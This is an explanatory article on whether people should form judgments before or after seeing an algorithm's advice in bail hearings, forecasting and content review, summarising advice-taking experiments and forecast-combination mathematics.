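# Human judgment before algorithmic advice in forecasting, courts and content review

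## What does it mean to judge before seeing the machine's answer?

Courts, forecasting teams, online platforms and testing companies often have a person and an algorithm assess the same case. The person can answer before seeing the algorithm's output, after seeing it, or without ever seeing it. This choice can change the result of the case, and it determines what anyone can later learn about whether the algorithm helped.

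At the first hearing after an arrest in the United States, a judge must decide whether to release the defendant until trial. One consideration is the chance that the defendant will miss a court date. Many courts supply a risk score, an algorithm's estimate of how likely a defendant is to miss court or face a new arrest. Suppose the judge, on the file alone, would put the chance of a missed date at 40%, while the algorithm's estimate is 70%. The 70% is invented to make the arithmetic easier to follow, and real scores are lower. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), used across four states and many counties, grades the risk of missing court from 1 to 6. In the data behind the tool, even a score of 6 corresponded to only a 40% rate of missing court, according to a factsheet from Stanford Law School (2019).

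### Three ways to handle one defendant

In a human-first sequence, the judge records an answer, then sees the algorithm's output and may revise. For example, the judge writes down 40%, reads 70% in the algorithm's report and settles on 49%. All three numbers are kept on record. This sequence takes some extra time, and the final answer is no longer independent of the machine. The judge may also be slow to move away from the first number after committing to it.

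In an AI-first sequence, the judge sees the output before or while forming a first answer. If the output is 70% and the judge answers 60% after reading it along with the file, we can't tell from those two numbers how much the output influenced the answer. The judge might have said 60% anyway, started near 40% and moved most of the way towards 70%, or started at 58% and barely moved. Asking the judge afterwards would not settle it, because by then the judge has no opinion formed without the output to report.

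In independent combination, the judge answers without seeing the algorithm's score, and a fixed rule combines the two. If the judge answers 40% and the algorithm's output is 70%, a plain average gives 55%. Both original answers are preserved, but nobody can adjust either one in response to the other. The PSA computes its score for missing court from four facts, which *How the PSA Works*, by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), a group that supports courts using the tool, lists as a pending charge, any prior conviction, and missed hearings within and beyond the past two years. These facts don't include the reason for a missed hearing, so if the file holds a hospital letter that explains last year's, the judge can consider it in reaching the 40% but cannot use it to correct the 70%.

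In the human-first sequence, a person decides in each case how much the machine's answer should count, whereas in independent combination a rule fixes this beforehand. People often confuse the two because both begin with an answer from someone who has not seen the machine's. Unlike an AI-first record, a human-first record contains everything needed to calculate the combination later, since the stored 40% and 70% average to 55% whatever the judge did next.

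*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) uses "AI-first" and "human-first" for the two workflows in which a person sees the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) calls the first "concurrent" and the second "sequential". Psychologists have long studied the human-first version as the "judge-advisor system". The "judge" in that phrase is anyone who receives advice, so "decision maker" is the safer term. In *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), for example, decision makers read a defendant's profile, predicted whether the person would reoffend within two years, looked at predictions from one or more AI advisers, and then predicted again.

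In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants made a judgment before seeing the machine's answer. Courts tend to use the opposite order. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) describes judges receiving PSA scores before or during the hearing. Much of the laboratory evidence therefore concerns an order that judges seldom experience.

### Measuring how far someone moved, and whether it helped

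The usual measure of movement is the weight of advice. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, defined it for experiments in which students estimated the dates of historical events, saw another student's estimate and answered again:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

For the judge who went from 40% to 49% after seeing the algorithm's estimate of 70%, the weight on the advice is (49 − 40) / (70 − 40) = 0.3. The judge moved three tenths of the way to the algorithm's estimate, so the final answer is a weighted average of the advice and the first answer: 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 40 = 49. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means the person adopted it.

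The formula has some limitations. When the advice equals the first answer, it divides by zero, so researchers drop those cases. A judge who responds to the 70% advice by moving down to 30% gets a negative weight, which no longer describes a blend of the first answer and the advice. If the first answer was 68%, a one-point move to 69% gives a weight of 0.5, even though the judge's answer barely changed. Averages can also obscure how individuals use advice, which Himmelstein and Budescu (2022) model as a choice among declining, adopting and compromising. An average of 0.3 could come from ten people who each moved three tenths of the way to the advice, or from seven who ignored it and three who adopted it fully.

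Many decisions are yes or no, so a person cannot move partway toward the algorithm's answer. For these decisions, researchers measure deference, which is how often a person adopts the algorithm's answer when it differs from their own, and they sort the cases by who was right. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) distinguishes four outcomes. Someone who starts out right and gets wrong advice can keep their answer (correct self-reliance) or switch (over-reliance). Someone who starts out wrong and gets correct advice can switch (correct AI reliance) or keep their answer (incorrect self-reliance). Cases where the first answer and the advice agree give no information about reliance.

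If a study doesn't record people's answers before they see the machine's, researchers can't distinguish those who adopted the machine's mistake from those who had already made it on their own. Under what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, both groups count as over-reliant.

Neither measure shows whether changing a percentage made it more accurate. Researchers commonly check this with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the defendant misses court, the final answer of 49% scores (0.49 − 1)² = 0.26. Some studies report 1 minus this score, so the same forecast scores 0.74 and higher is better. A reader has to check which version each study uses before comparing results across studies.

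| Answer | Brier score if the defendant misses court | Brier score if the defendant appears |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's first answer, 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Judge's final answer, 49% | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Average of judge and algorithm, 55% | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Algorithm's estimate, 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |

In a single case, moving toward the algorithm looks wise or foolish depending on what one defendant did, so only the average over many cases is a useful measure of judgment. The Brier score also encourages people to report what they believe, because over many cases someone who believes the chance is 40% can expect the lowest penalty by saying 40%.

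### Moving too far and moving too little

The order of answering might lead people to end up too close to the machine's answer or too far from it. One cause of ending up too close is anchoring, the pull of a number that a person saw before answering, regardless of its value as evidence. Tversky and Kahneman isolated this effect in a 1974 experiment. They spun a wheel, rigged to stop at 10 or 65, and then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The wheel's number held no information about the United Nations, so any pull toward it was a mistake.

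An algorithm's estimate is different because it usually contains information. In *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, Collins (2025) therefore argues that researchers apply the label "anchoring bias" too freely, because a person who gives weight to a machine with a good stated record is using evidence, even when the machine turns out to be wrong. That seems right, so moving toward the algorithm's estimate is not in itself a sign of bias.

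Automation bias is accepting a machine's output without checking it against other available evidence. A judge who adopts the machine's 70% without opening the hospital letter shows this bias, but one who adopts it after reading the letter and finding it unconvincing does not, even though both have a weight of advice of 1. The European Commission's text of *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act describes automation bias as a "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output. It requires that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to stay aware of this tendency and override the output, but does not prescribe when they should see that output. The Act so far applies only in part and takes full effect in 2028, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

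The opposite error is egocentric discounting, which means giving one's own opinion more weight relative to advice than its accuracy warrants. Yaniv argues that people do this because they can recall the reasons for their own estimate but not those for the adviser's, so their own seems better supported. However, a low weight of advice does not prove discounting because, as *Context of advice* points out, that weight must be compared with the best possible one.

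A first answer given before seeing the advice makes that comparison possible. Suppose someone has kept first answers, advice and final answers for a thousand cases, and all the outcomes are known. An analyst can blend each first answer with the advice, using the same weight on the advice in every case, and find the weight from 0 to 1 that gives the lowest average Brier score. If the person's own average weight was 0.3, they moved too little if the best weight is 0.5 and too much if it is 0.1. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) likewise assumes access to the person's own prediction, because without it an analyst can't tell how well an ideal combination of person and machine would have done.

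This method shows the size of an error but not its cause. To identify automation bias, an observer would also need to know what other evidence the person looked at. Asking for a first answer may also change the final one, so records of people who answered first do not show what they would have done if they had seen the machine's answer at the start. Measuring the effect of the order requires an experiment that randomly assigns people or cases to different orders.

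### Where the truth comes out, and where it does not

Of the three settings, forecasting is the one where judgments are easiest to evaluate. A forecaster, working alone or for a company, an agency or a public tournament, states the probability of an event or estimates a quantity such as next quarter's sales. The algorithm's output takes the same form, so weight of advice and the Brier score both apply directly. The outcome is known by a set date, and the forecast usually doesn't affect it. The main difficulties are waiting for outcomes and gathering enough questions to average out luck.

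In an American bail hearing, the algorithm produces risk scores, but a judge makes the decision. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) gives two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest, plus a flag for violence. A locally written table then matches the scores to conditions of release. According to APPR's *About the Public Safety Assessment*, judges typically also have the facts of the case, the strength of the evidence and the person's ties to the community. They always make the final decision and can override the recommendation based on the scores. A fixed rule could therefore combine two estimates of risk, but it could not make the decision.

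Courts can observe whether defendants miss a hearing or are rearrested only if a judge releases them. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. If a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants and 14 of them miss court, the total had everyone been released could have been anything from 14 to 44. Estimating the missing outcomes from similar defendants who were released is risky, because judges probably detain people partly for reasons missing from the data, as *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) warns. The tools' data can have the same gap. According to Stanford Law School, the roughly 750,000 cases behind the PSA included only defendants who had been released at some point before trial.

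Comparisons between arrangements are also less reliable. If judges who see a score detain more of the people with high scores, the defendants left to count are easier to predict, so the average Brier score can improve even if nobody's judgment has improved.

Random assignment gets around part of this. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows how, for a county where judges chose between cash bail and release without a deposit. A judge can err by releasing someone who then misses court, or by demanding bail from someone who would have appeared without it. Court records show only the first kind of error. The number of errors of the second kind equals the number of defendants who would have appeared without bail, minus those who were released and did appear. The number who would have appeared without bail, N per 100 defendants, is unknown,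 but if chance alone determines in which cases the judge sees the score, N is the same on average with and without it.

Suppose that N of every 100 defendants would appear in court if released without bail. An error is either releasing someone who then misses court or demanding bail from someone who would have appeared without it. Without the score, judges release 70 people, of whom 14 miss court and 56 appear, so they make 14 + (N − 56) = N − 42 errors. With the score, they release 60, of whom 8 miss court and 52 appear, so they make 8 + (N − 52) = N − 44 errors. If both kinds of error count equally, the score prevents two errors per 100 cases, though the total number of errors is unknown because N is unknown. The method gives only a range for the algorithm deciding alone, because the algorithm would release some people from whom the judge demanded bail, and it is unknown whether they would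 have appeared without it.

Content review, which covers moderation and essay grading, often has no outcome to check judgments against. A moderator decides whether a post breaks a platform's rules, with a label or a probability from a classifier. A grader gives an essay a mark, and a scoring program produces one on the same scale. No later event reveals whether the post was harassment or the essay deserved a 4. Fact-checking is a partial exception, since some claims have an answer that anyone can look up. Otherwise, "accuracy" means agreement with a panel of experienced moderators or a second grader. If these reviewers saw the machine's verdict before giving their own, their agreement with it will make the machine look more accurate than it is.

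## Do people who have already answered take too little advice?

People who have already answered usually take too little advice, at least when the adviser is about as good as they are. In most experiments, people who answer a question and then see someone else's estimate move about a third of the way towards it, when moving halfway would make their answers more accurate. But people favour an opinion they hold whether or not anyone has asked them to write it down, and people who see the advice first make other mistakes. The evidence therefore doesn't support blaming the order or concluding that people should see advice first.

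Most of this research used human advisers. Studies that put an algorithm in the adviser's place came later and borrowed the same design.

### How the experiment works

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, credit the judge-advisor design to Sniezek and Buckley (1995). In a typical version, Yaniv asked 30 students for the dates of 15 events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. When they had finished, the same questions came up again, each with the student's own estimate and one from an adviser. A student might see 1905 as their own answer and 1830 as the adviser's, and then had to enter a final answer. (The canal opened in 1869.)

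The computer drew each adviser's estimate at random from those of 50 earlier students, so advisers and decision makers had similar knowledge. The students did not learn the correct dates during the study. Yaniv paid a small bonus for every final estimate with a lower-than-average error, which gave the students a reason to use the advice well.

The students' mean weight of advice was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 averaged below 0.5. The advice deserved more weight. The advisers' estimates missed the true date by 50 years on average, and the students' own first answers by 56. Yaniv used the true dates to work out the best weight for each answer, and these averaged 0.44.

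Discounting the advice added little error, however, because most of the benefit came from considering a second opinion at all. Even at the low weight the students gave it, the advice cut their average error from 56 years to 45. Adding 0.17 to every weight, the gap between 0.27 and 0.44, would have reduced the error by only another 3% to 6%, a gain that could be due to chance.

In earlier experiments of the same kind, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) found that people gave more weight to good advisers than to poor ones but discounted both. Logg and colleagues put the usual weight on advice at 30% to 35%. Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues (2023) reviewed 143 studies in *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* and also found a weight of about a third. That figure applies to estimates of quantities. The review found weaker evidence of discounting when people chose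 between options, and in one experiment on whether a stock would rise or fall, participants relied on advisers more than the advisers' records warranted. Moderators who make yes-or-no decisions may therefore not discount advice to the same degree.

Whether a third is too little depends on the adviser. The standard rule, which *Context of advice* sets out, is to weight each estimate by its precision. If the two people's errors are independent and neither of them tends to guess too high or too low, this gives

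best weight on advice = own squared error / (own squared error + adviser's squared error)

where each squared error is an average over many questions. Equally good people should give each other a weight of 0.5. A weight of one third is right only if the adviser's squared error is twice one's own, which means that the adviser's typical miss is about 1.4 times as large. If the adviser's typical miss is half as large as one's own, the best weight is 0.8. A person who moves a third of the way towards every adviser therefore gives up the most when the adviser is much better, and being much better is the usual reason for installing an algorithm.

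### Why people discount advice

Two of the results fit Yaniv's explanation that people can recall only their own reasons. Students whose first answers were less accurate gave the advice a weight of 0.33, compared with 0.20 for the more accurate half, as one would expect if they had less in memory to set against it. In another experiment, the computer made up the advice by adding years to the student's answer or subtracting them. Half of this advice pointed towards the true date and half away from it, and students gave more weight to the half that pointed towards it. They didn't know the date, but presumably they remembered something that made one direction more plausible.

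*Context of advice* describes a study by Trouche and colleagues (2018) that is harder to reconcile with Yaniv's account. The researchers secretly swapped each person's first answer with the advice. Participants then favoured the number they took to be their own, although it was the adviser's. If people favoured their own answers because they remembered their reasons, they should have leaned towards the number those reasons had produced. A defender of the account could reply that people quickly find reasons for any number they believe they gave, but then the reasons would follow from the belief that the number is theirs.

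Another explanation is overconfidence: people think they are better at the task than their adviser. In one experiment by Logg and colleagues, participants rated their confidence in their own future estimate at 2.86 and in another participant's at 2.53. They had not yet seen the facts they would base the estimate on, so they had no reasons to recall. Kämmer and colleagues also report that people take less advice when something unrelated to knowledge, such as a feeling of power, has raised their confidence. Yaniv objects that a self-serving bias cannot easily explain why people respond to the quality of advice and to the limits of their own knowledge. The objection seems weak, since people can overrate themselves relative to everyone and still tell a good adviser from a poor one.

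The third explanation is that discounting advice is a sensible habit that looks foolish only in a laboratory. Elsewhere, advisers may be careless or have something to gain, so a person who trusts everyone equally will sometimes be misled. Jaquiery's *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* argues this and tests part of it. Participants estimated dates with help from two advisers, whose advice a computer generated in the same way. The instructions said that one adviser would give the best advice they could and that the other might sometimes mislead people. Even when participants judged a piece of advice to be honest, they gave it a weight of 0.67 if it came from the first adviser and 0.48 if it came from the second. The comparison rests on only 15 people, although an earlier run of the same experiment had the same result.

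Caution can't fully explain how people weigh advice either, because cautious people would give no weight to numbers they were told were random. *Context of advice* reports that people gave some weight to numbers labelled as the output of a random number generator, roughly as much as they gave to human advisers not labelled as highly expert.

These explanations are probably all true to some degree, but they imply different remedies. If people discount a machine's advice because they cannot see its reasons, explaining its output should help. If they are wary of an adviser they don't know, a published record of its accuracy should help more. Kämmer and colleagues list other possible causes, including anticipated regret and the fear of looking incompetent. Experiments in which people sit alone at a computer and take advice from strangers are poorly suited to detecting either, and both could matter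 more in a courtroom or an office.

### What happens when people cannot form an opinion

If people's own opinions keep them from using advice well, people without an opinion should use it better. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2011) tested this in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions* by asking students to estimate the calories in various foods.

In their first study, 34 students saw the name of each food, estimated its calories, saw five other people's estimates and then estimated again. Another 33 students saw only a letter, such as "D" or "K", in place of the name, and had to rely on six estimates from people who had known what the food was. The researchers paid a bonus for each estimate within 15% of the true value.

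The students who knew the food missed by 91.2 calories on average with their first answers and by 76.2 after seeing the advice. The students who didn't know what they were estimating missed by 66.0. A plain average of the same six numbers would have missed by about 55, less than either group.

| Average error, in calories | First answer, food known | Final answer, food known | Answer, food hidden | Plain average of the estimates |
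|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 91.2 | 76.2 | 66.0 | about 55 |
| Study 2 | not collected | 76.0 | 66.1 | about 54 |
| Study 3 | not collected | 78.2 | 63.9, then 66.2 once the name was revealed | about 57 |

The students who knew the food kept their first answer unchanged 52.5% of the time. The other group's list began with a stranger's estimate instead, and they adopted it in only 12.3% of cases. To show how much information the first group wasted, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel averaged random sets of estimates of different sizes. Averages of two estimates had an error of 74.1, slightly better than the students who knew the food, even though those students had six opinions to use. The students who didn't know the food did about as well as an average of three.

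This first study doesn't show why people who answered first did worse. They may have felt bound to the answer they had entered, or simply having an opinion may have been enough. In the second study, 89 students saw six estimates at once without giving a first answer. The only difference was whether the name of the food appeared with the estimates. The gap was almost the same as in the first study, 76.0 against 66.1.

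People apparently formed an opinion as soon as they read the food's name, then favoured the estimates close to it. This is an inference, because no one recorded those opinions, but the final answers are consistent with it. The answers of students who knew the food were 69 calories from the plain average of the six estimates, compared with 43 calories for the other students.

The most useful comparison for a human-first sequence is between the two groups who knew the food. Those who wrote down an answer before seeing the advice ended with an error of 76.2, and those who saw the advice together with the question ended with 76.0. The groups were in separate studies, so the comparison is not randomised, but it shows no sign that recording an answer first makes people use advice worse.

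The third study tested what happens if the opinion comes late. Students first answered from five estimates without knowing the food, with an error of 63.9. They then learned its name and could revise their answer, which they did about 80% of the time. The revisions were large, with the two answers 56 calories apart on average. The students' error hardly changed, at 66.2, and stayed well below the 78.2 of students who had known the food from the start. Yet learning the name raised their confidence from 44% to 60%. In all three studies, the students working blind were less confident than the students they outperformed.

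Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel acknowledge that hiding the question is less practical outside a laboratory, and that suspending judgment matters less when the decision maker knows more than the advisers. Their results are also hard to apply to a single algorithm, because the students who didn't know what the food was did well by blending five or six opinions. A judge who had a risk score but no file could do little except copy the score. Even with several opinions, a plain average did better than people, so these studies support combining independent answers by a rule more strongly than they support keeping the facts from the person who decides.

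### What happens when the advice comes first

Across five studies, Rader, Soll and Larrick (2015), in *Pushing away from representative advice*, compared people who formed a judgment before receiving advice with people who received the advice first.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice* describes two of the experiments, in which people guessed someone's age from a photograph. In one, 605 participants could earn a small bonus for a guess within three years of the true age. Half saw the advice before the photograph. The rest guessed from the photograph first, then saw the advice and could revise. The researchers told everyone that the advice was another participant's answer, but it was the median guess of a separate group, which is normally better than one person's.

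People who saw the advice before guessing were less likely to end up close to it than people who had guessed first, although one might expect them to stick to the first number they saw. Rader and colleagues call this "pushing away". The people who saw the advice first also had less confidence in it, and in another of the studies they were more likely to judge it unfavourably and to look for further cues.

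To see how this can happen, suppose people are guessing someone's age from their face, and the median guess is 41. Someone who guesses 42 unaided and then reads 41 takes it as confirmation and stays close to 42. Many people are in this position, because the median lies in the middle of the unaided guesses. Someone who reads 41 first treats it as a starting point, looks for signs that the person is older or younger, finds some and settles on 45.

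To test accuracy, the researchers ran an experiment with 1,232 people and varied the quality of the advice. Some people received the median, and others a number much too high or too low, such as 20 or 60 for a man of 40. With both kinds of advice, people who saw it first were less accurate than those who guessed first, because they stayed too close to the bad numbers and moved too far from the good ones. Both groups were still more accurate than people who had no advice.

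A single habit can lead people to rely too little on good advice and too much on very bad advice. If they start from the advice and adjust, they tend to make a good number worse and to adjust a very bad one too little.

Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel recommend suspending judgment, while Rader and colleagues recommend judging first, but the two papers made different comparisons. The students who did well in the calorie studies could not form an opinion about the food. In the age studies, everyone saw the photograph and formed an opinion, either independently or with someone else's number already in mind. Having an opinion may make people use advice less well, and people who are going to form one anyway may still do better to form it before the advice arrives.

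The students in the third calorie study saw advice first and still did well, which counts against answering first. But they had several estimates and had settled on a summary of them before learning which food it was, and a person with only one piece of advice has nothing to summarise. The age studies are a closer match for a single algorithm advising someone who has read the case, and their results favour answering first.

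### Do people treat an algorithm's advice differently?

Logg and colleagues kept the advice identical and changed only its label. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then saw an estimate of 163 pounds. This was the average guess of 415 earlier participants, and it was one pound below his actual weight. Some people read that the estimate was an average of other people's guesses, and others read that an algorithm had calculated it from such guesses. Both descriptions were true, since averaging is a simple algorithm. The mean weight of advice was 0.45 with the algorithm label and 0.30 with the human label.

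People also gave more weight to algorithmic advice than to human advice when they forecast the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and when they predicted how attractive and funny one stranger would find another (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the results of the attraction experiment. On average, the researchers expected people to give human advice more weight, by 0.14.

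People still took too little of the algorithm's advice. In another experiment, with 671 participants, the human adviser was one person picked at random, while the algorithm drew on estimates from 314 people. Participants should therefore have given a weight of about 0.5 to the person's advice and close to 1 to the algorithm's. They actually gave 0.24 and 0.34. The algorithm label raised the weight slightly, but participants fell further short of the best weight for the algorithm than for the person.

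The preference for algorithms also depends on who the human adviser is. Logg and colleagues compared the algorithm with ordinary participants. *Context of advice* reports that when Önkal and colleagues (2009) compared a statistical model with a human expert in a stock-price task, people gave the model less weight.

Logg and colleagues compared 70 professionals who worked in US national security with 301 online workers. Both groups estimated the man's weight and then gave probabilities for three events: Tesla delivering more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, a Western government imposing sanctions over a cyberattack that year, and Britain formally starting its exit from the European Union by mid-2017. The online workers gave more weight to advice from the algorithm than to advice from people. The professionals gave little weight to either, less than the 30% usual in such experiments. The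 two groups' forecasts were about equally accurate when the advice was labelled as human, but the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the online workers' when it was labelled as an algorithm's.

Three forecasts are weak evidence for the warning about experts that people often draw from this result. The advised probabilities were 20% for Tesla reaching the mark, which it did not, and 12% and 54% for the other two events, which both happened. Their average Brier score, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.34, worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by answering 50% every time. It is well documented that the professionals gave the advice little weight, but it is much less certain how much accuracy professionals in general lose by doing so.

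The latest measurements are close to the old ones. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026), 69 participants played a city manager and forecast quantities such as the number of applications to a grant programme. After giving a first answer, they saw advice that supposedly came from the city's own AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert. The researchers had fixed all the numbers in advance, so no live AI took part. The weights participants gave the advice, averaged person by person, were 0.38 for the city's AI, 0.41 for the personal AI and 0.44 for the expert.

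Liu and Sinchaisri got much higher figures from the same data, 0.65, 0.55 and 0.55, when they pooled all the rounds and looked for the single weight that best fitted the final answers. This method gives more influence to rounds with large disagreements than averaging the weights from each round does. Suppose the advice is 10 units away in one round and the person doesn't move, and in the next it is 100 units away and they move 60. The average of the two weights is 0.3, but the best-fitting single weight is about 0.6. The choice of method could explain much of the difference between a study that reports reluctance and one that reports heavy reliance. It also changes the ranking of the sources, though the experiment couldn't settle that ranking because everyone met the sources in the same order and with different tasks.

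The higher pooled figures suggest that people moved proportionally further when the AI disagreed with them strongly. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, found something similar in a much larger set of answers. They showed 377 participants photographs of faces and asked for the probability that the person in each was over 21. An AI system then labelled each face "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their answers. The study collected 60,252 pairs of answers from before and after the advice.

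On average, people moved their answers 7 percentage points towards the AI's verdict. (This is not a weight of advice, because the AI gave no number to move towards.) They barely moved when the AI agreed with a fairly confident first answer, and moved furthest when it contradicted a confident one.

A simple calculation gives the opposite pattern. If an AI is right 80% of the time for both age groups, its verdict multiplies the odds by four. Someone at 50% who hears "over 21" should go to 80%, a rise of 30 points, while someone at 5% should go only to 17%, a rise of 12. Half of the participants learned nothing about the AI's accuracy, but the pattern was the same among those who were informed of it. It may also be reasonable for people to take a flat contradiction as a sign that they have misjudged the face. Either way, a confident first answer did not stop people from changing their estimates.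 In Yaniv's date experiments, by contrast, the more knowledgeable students gave distant advice the least weight. *Context of advice* lists other studies on both sides, and how disagreement affects advice-taking is still unsettled.

### Is it a bias to follow a better adviser?

Some researchers worry about the opposite problem, that people who see an AI's answer anchor on it. Collins examines two experiments in which Rastogi and colleagues (2022) tried to show this. Online workers predicted whether students would pass a class, with help from an AI. The researchers told them the AI was 85% accurate and chose practice cases that matched that figure. In the first experiment, the AI was about 66% accurate on the test cases before the researchers reversed eight of its 36 predictions, which lowered its accuracy to 58%. They counted agreement with the reversed predictions as anchoring.

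Collins replies that these workers were acting on the evidence they had. In the second experiment, people with the AI were less accurate than people without it when the AI was wrong, more accurate when it was right, and about as accurate overall. To avoid the losses, the workers would have had to ignore advice they had good reason to trust, and they would have lost the gains too. He adds that the usual mistake is to move too far from the machine's advice. In data from Dietvorst and colleagues (2018), participants who chose to use a model's forecasts and could change ten of them made those forecasts less accurate.

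The objection is sound, and the results of Logg and colleagues support the view that people more often take too little from a good algorithm than too much. But it does not show that anchoring is harmless or rare. In some experiments, people moved towards a number from a random number generator, which cannot be explained as reasonable use of evidence because the number contained none.

The age-guessing experiments provide a better test. Both groups saw the same photographs and the same advice, with the same description of its source, but those who saw the advice first were less accurate. The order would not have mattered if people were simply weighing evidence, so at least part of how that group used the advice was a mistake, however good or bad the adviser was.

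People also erred in both directions, which complicates the common fear that seeing an algorithm's output first will make them defer to it. They may well stay too close to the output when it is badly wrong, but when it is good, they may end up further from it than if they had answered first.

### Side effects of answering first

Answering first changes how people respond to advice that agrees with them. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* (Soll, Palley and Rader, 2022) found that when a good adviser largely agreed with someone's first estimate, the estimate hardly moved but the person became significantly more confident. The weight of advice doesn't capture this added confidence because it measures only how far the estimate moves. People tend to be overconfident already, so the extra confidence can do harm. A forecaster whose estimate matches an algorithm's may keep the same estimate but bet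 more on it.

*What's Accessible Is Expressible* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports two experiments with 2,109 participants, in which people who had engaged more deeply with a decision before seeking advice were more likely to tell the adviser what they thought. The adviser then starts from that opinion, and the advice is no longer independent. A risk score calculated from four facts about a defendant is not affected by the judge's opinion, but a chat assistant receives whatever the user types, including a first guess. Someone who wants an independent second opinion from a chat assistant should record their own answer elsewhere and leave it out of the question.

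## If the algorithm predicts better, what can an independent human judgment add?

A person who is less accurate than an algorithm can still improve its predictions if the two make different mistakes. The larger the gap in accuracy, the more their mistakes need to differ. Short formulas give the exact difference required for estimates and for yes-or-no decisions. People's mistakes often don't differ enough, because cases that are hard for the algorithm tend to be hard for people too.

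### The best weights for two estimates

Suppose a company has two forecasts of next month's sales. The algorithm's forecasts typically miss by 10 units and a manager's by 15, where "typically" means the square root of the average squared error. Neither tends to guess too high or too low, and the manager doesn't see the algorithm's forecast. A fixed rule gives the manager's forecast a weight of w and the algorithm's a weight of 1 − w. If a is the algorithm's typical error, h the manager's and r the correlation between their errors, the average squared error of the combined forecast is

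w²h² + (1 − w)²a² + 2w(1 − w)rah

Setting the slope of this expression to zero gives the weight with the lowest error:

best weight on the person = (a² − rah) / (a² + h² − 2rah)

*Forecast combinations* (2022) credits this method to Bates and Granger (1969). If the errors are unrelated, r is 0 and the formula becomes the usual rule of weighting each estimate by its precision.

The denominator is the average squared gap between the two forecasts, which is positive if they ever differ. The weight is therefore positive only when a² is larger than rah, which means r is smaller than a/h. So a less accurate person helps only if the correlation of errors is below the ratio of the algorithm's error to the person's, which here is 10/15, or about 0.67.

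With a correlation of 0.3, the manager's forecast should get a weight of 55/235, or about 0.23, which reduces the typical error from the algorithm's 10 to about 9.3. With a correlation of 0.8, the formula gives a weight of −0.24, which means moving the algorithm's forecast slightly away from the manager's. The manager then makes much the same errors as the algorithm, only larger, so the gap between their forecasts gives some indication of whether both are too high or too low. But a company would need a very reliable estimate of the correlation to use this information, so in practice it should give the manager's forecast no weight.

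| Correlation of errors | Best weight on the person | Error with that weight | Error of a plain average | Error if the person moves a third of the way to the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 8.3 | 9.0 | 10.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.23 | 9.3 | 10.2 | 11.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 9.8 | 10.9 | 12.0 |
| 0.67 | 0 | 10.0 | 11.5 | 12.5 |
| 0.8 | none | 10.0 | 11.9 | 12.8 |

A plain average beats this algorithm only if the correlation is below 0.25. The last column shows the manager's error if the manager sees the algorithm's forecast and moves a third of the way towards it, as people in advice experiments usually do. The error drops well below 15 in every row but never reaches the algorithm's 10.

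To calculate these weights, the company needs the error sizes and the correlation, which in practice it has to estimate from past forecasts. *A Bayesian Framework for Combining Valuation Estimates* (2007) warns that weights estimated this way may not reduce the error on new cases. If the company assumes that the errors are uncorrelated when their correlation is 0.8, it will give the manager a weight of 0.31 and have an error of 11.0, which is larger than the algorithm's error alone.

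### How similar are the mistakes?

*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) compared people's predictions with those of large language models on forecasting and social-science benchmarks, and found that human and model errors were positively correlated. Telling a model to focus on factors that others might have missed lowered the correlation but did not consistently remove it.

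A gain is still possible when the errors are positively correlated, as the table shows, but it is harder to count on. Byun and Wilder prove this for a person who knows their own accuracy but is unsure how good the AI is. If the errors are unrelated or negatively correlated, and the AI's predictions are at least somewhat informative, some rule for using those predictions is certain to improve on the person alone. If the errors are positively correlated, a guarantee is possible only when the AI is good enough, and the person's own information poor enough, to make up for the correlation. Both results are about improving on the person alone, which is easier than improving on the algorithm.

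People can also misjudge how much their information overlaps with the algorithm's. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models someone who treats the AI's information as independent of their own when some of it is shared. This person counts the shared part twice and takes agreement as confirmation. A forecaster and an algorithm that have both relied on last year's figures will tend to agree whether or not those figures are still a good guide. Double counting may be one reason people become more confident when good advice matches their first estimate. A rule that gives each judgment the right weight accounts for the overlap automatically.

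### Yes-or-no decisions need another person

When the answers are numbers, a rule can move the algorithm's estimate slightly towards the person's, but a yes-or-no answer can't be adjusted slightly. If the person and the algorithm disagree and we know only how often each is right, the best rule always sides with the more accurate one, so a less accurate person never changes the result. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) cites a proof by Peng and colleagues that rules based only on overall accuracy generally can't outperform both partners. To do that, a rule needs more information, such as the person's confidence, the details of the case or another person's answer.

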